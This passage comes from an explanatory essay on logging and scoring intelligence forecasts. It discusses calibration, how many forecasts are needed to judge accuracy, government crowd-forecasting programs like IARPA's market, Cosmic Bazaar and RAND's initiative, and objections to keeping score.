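After the briefing, someone files the question, the date, every separate estimate, the combined figure, the leader's threshold and the decision. They also record what information the AI system had and which version the staff used, because a new version may perform differently. The damage assessors add the answer once they have settled it.

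After enough entries, the staff can draw a calibration chart, with the stated probability along the bottom and the share of those forecasts that came true up the side. If an office is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. If only 55 percent of an office's 70 percent forecasts come true, that point is below the diagonal, and the office should trust its next 70 percent forecast less.

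One chart for all subjects can hide bias in some of them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An office should therefore chart its forecasts about military operations separately, even though that chart will include fewer forecasts.

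### How many forecasts make a record

Twenty forecasts are very weak evidence of whether an office is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated office gives each of twenty events a 70 percent chance, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen. If the events another office calls 70 percent likely happen only 60 percent of the time, it would need about 170 such forecasts, or more than three years of weekly forecasts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error.

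Forecasts of small risks are even harder to check. If an office gives a 2 percent chance to each of fifty unrelated events and is right about the risk, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them will happen. Forecasts about the same war also provide less evidence of an office's accuracy than the same number of unrelated forecasts, because one mistaken belief about the enemy can make them all wrong.

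Many judgments are never logged. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief writes that the best intelligence work is often an email or a phone call to the policymaker, which nobody is likely to score. Secrecy can also keep forecasters from learning the outcome of an operation.

Even forecasting specialists write questions that nobody can settle. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74 percent. The government had just sponsored one, which later moved to RAND and has since closed. The researchers don't define "adopt", so it is unclear whether that counts.

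### What governments have tried

In 2010, IARPA and an ODNI office opened a prediction market on the US intelligence agencies' classified network. Participants traded for points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the agencies' written reports.

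That comparison comes from the study of 99 forecasts described earlier. The readers who turned the reports' wording into percentages also made their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's.

The market had almost no influence. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it. The National Intelligence Council took the market over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a finished system was outside its research mission, and funding ran out in 2020.

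Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to make such projects last. Sixty percent cited bureaucratic politics, such as analysts gaining nothing by using the forecasts and no office being responsible for them. Fifty-six percent cited decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48 percent said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent mentioned difficulty of use. The researchers found many of the participants through forecasting projects, so typical officials may be less sympathetic to forecasting.

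Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. Its questions included whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). An extract in The Living Library adds that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries took part in the first year, about 200 of them regularly. They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. By November 2021 they had made 19,000 forecasts.

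Ciocca and colleagues cited the program as an example for the United States, mainly because so many people used it. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that the program's results are not available, so outsiders can't judge whether it improved British intelligence. Martin described it in January 2026 as still running, but cited the 2021 article, so its present status is uncertain.

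The RAND Forecasting Initiative began as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER at the University of Maryland, where the National Intelligence Council sponsored it. RAND, an American research organization, relaunched it in September 2024. In *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), the initiative set the goal of leading the world in crowd forecasting on US policy questions.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative had closed by August 2026. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, 298 of them scored. RAND still promotes the method. In May, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argued that agencies should fit forecasting into their existing techniques.

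### Objections to keeping score

Analysts who choose their own questions can pick easy ones. The RAND program addressed this with a relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with others on the same questions. Answering an easy question then improves a forecaster's score very little, because everyone does well on it. But relative scores need long records too. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*, a page of joint questions that closed in January 2024, the top forecaster had answered six questions and the one in tenth place had answered one.

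The organizers can also choose easy questions. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that IARPA's tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and settle over those that mattered to policymakers. It recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions. For the depot, that would mean asking the leader what would count as success.

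Leaks are a more serious problem for military operations, because a question about a strike on 12 March gives away the plan. Of the 18 people who told Samotin and colleagues what kind of platform they preferred, nine wanted only an unclassified one, three only a classified one, and six both. An unclassified platform is reasonable for general questions about world politics. For a raid, the planning staff should keep their own log and show it only to a scorekeeper with the right clearance. The staff will have few forecasts to learn from, but the scorekeeper can combine their results with other units' without revealing targets.

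Analysts may also fear blame after a miss. One interviewee thought middle managers would dread a record of where they had been wrong, and Arc Digital reports that Philip Tetlock thinks American forecasting tournaments lapsed because they exposed experienced professionals as inaccurate. A manager can reduce this fear by showing individual scores only to the analyst and a trainer, and by judging nobody on a single forecast. A log can also protect analysts if the strike fails. One who gave it a 35 percent chance of success can prove it, and one who gave it 65 percent can point out that this left a 35 percent chance of failure. These measures won't reassure analysts whose leader punishes bad news.

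One official told Samotin and colleagues that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. That may be true of most choices, but a staff can check whether it's true of a particular one by asking the leader for the break-even probability before the briefing. Even when the decision doesn't need a precise figure, the staff should log one to build its track record.
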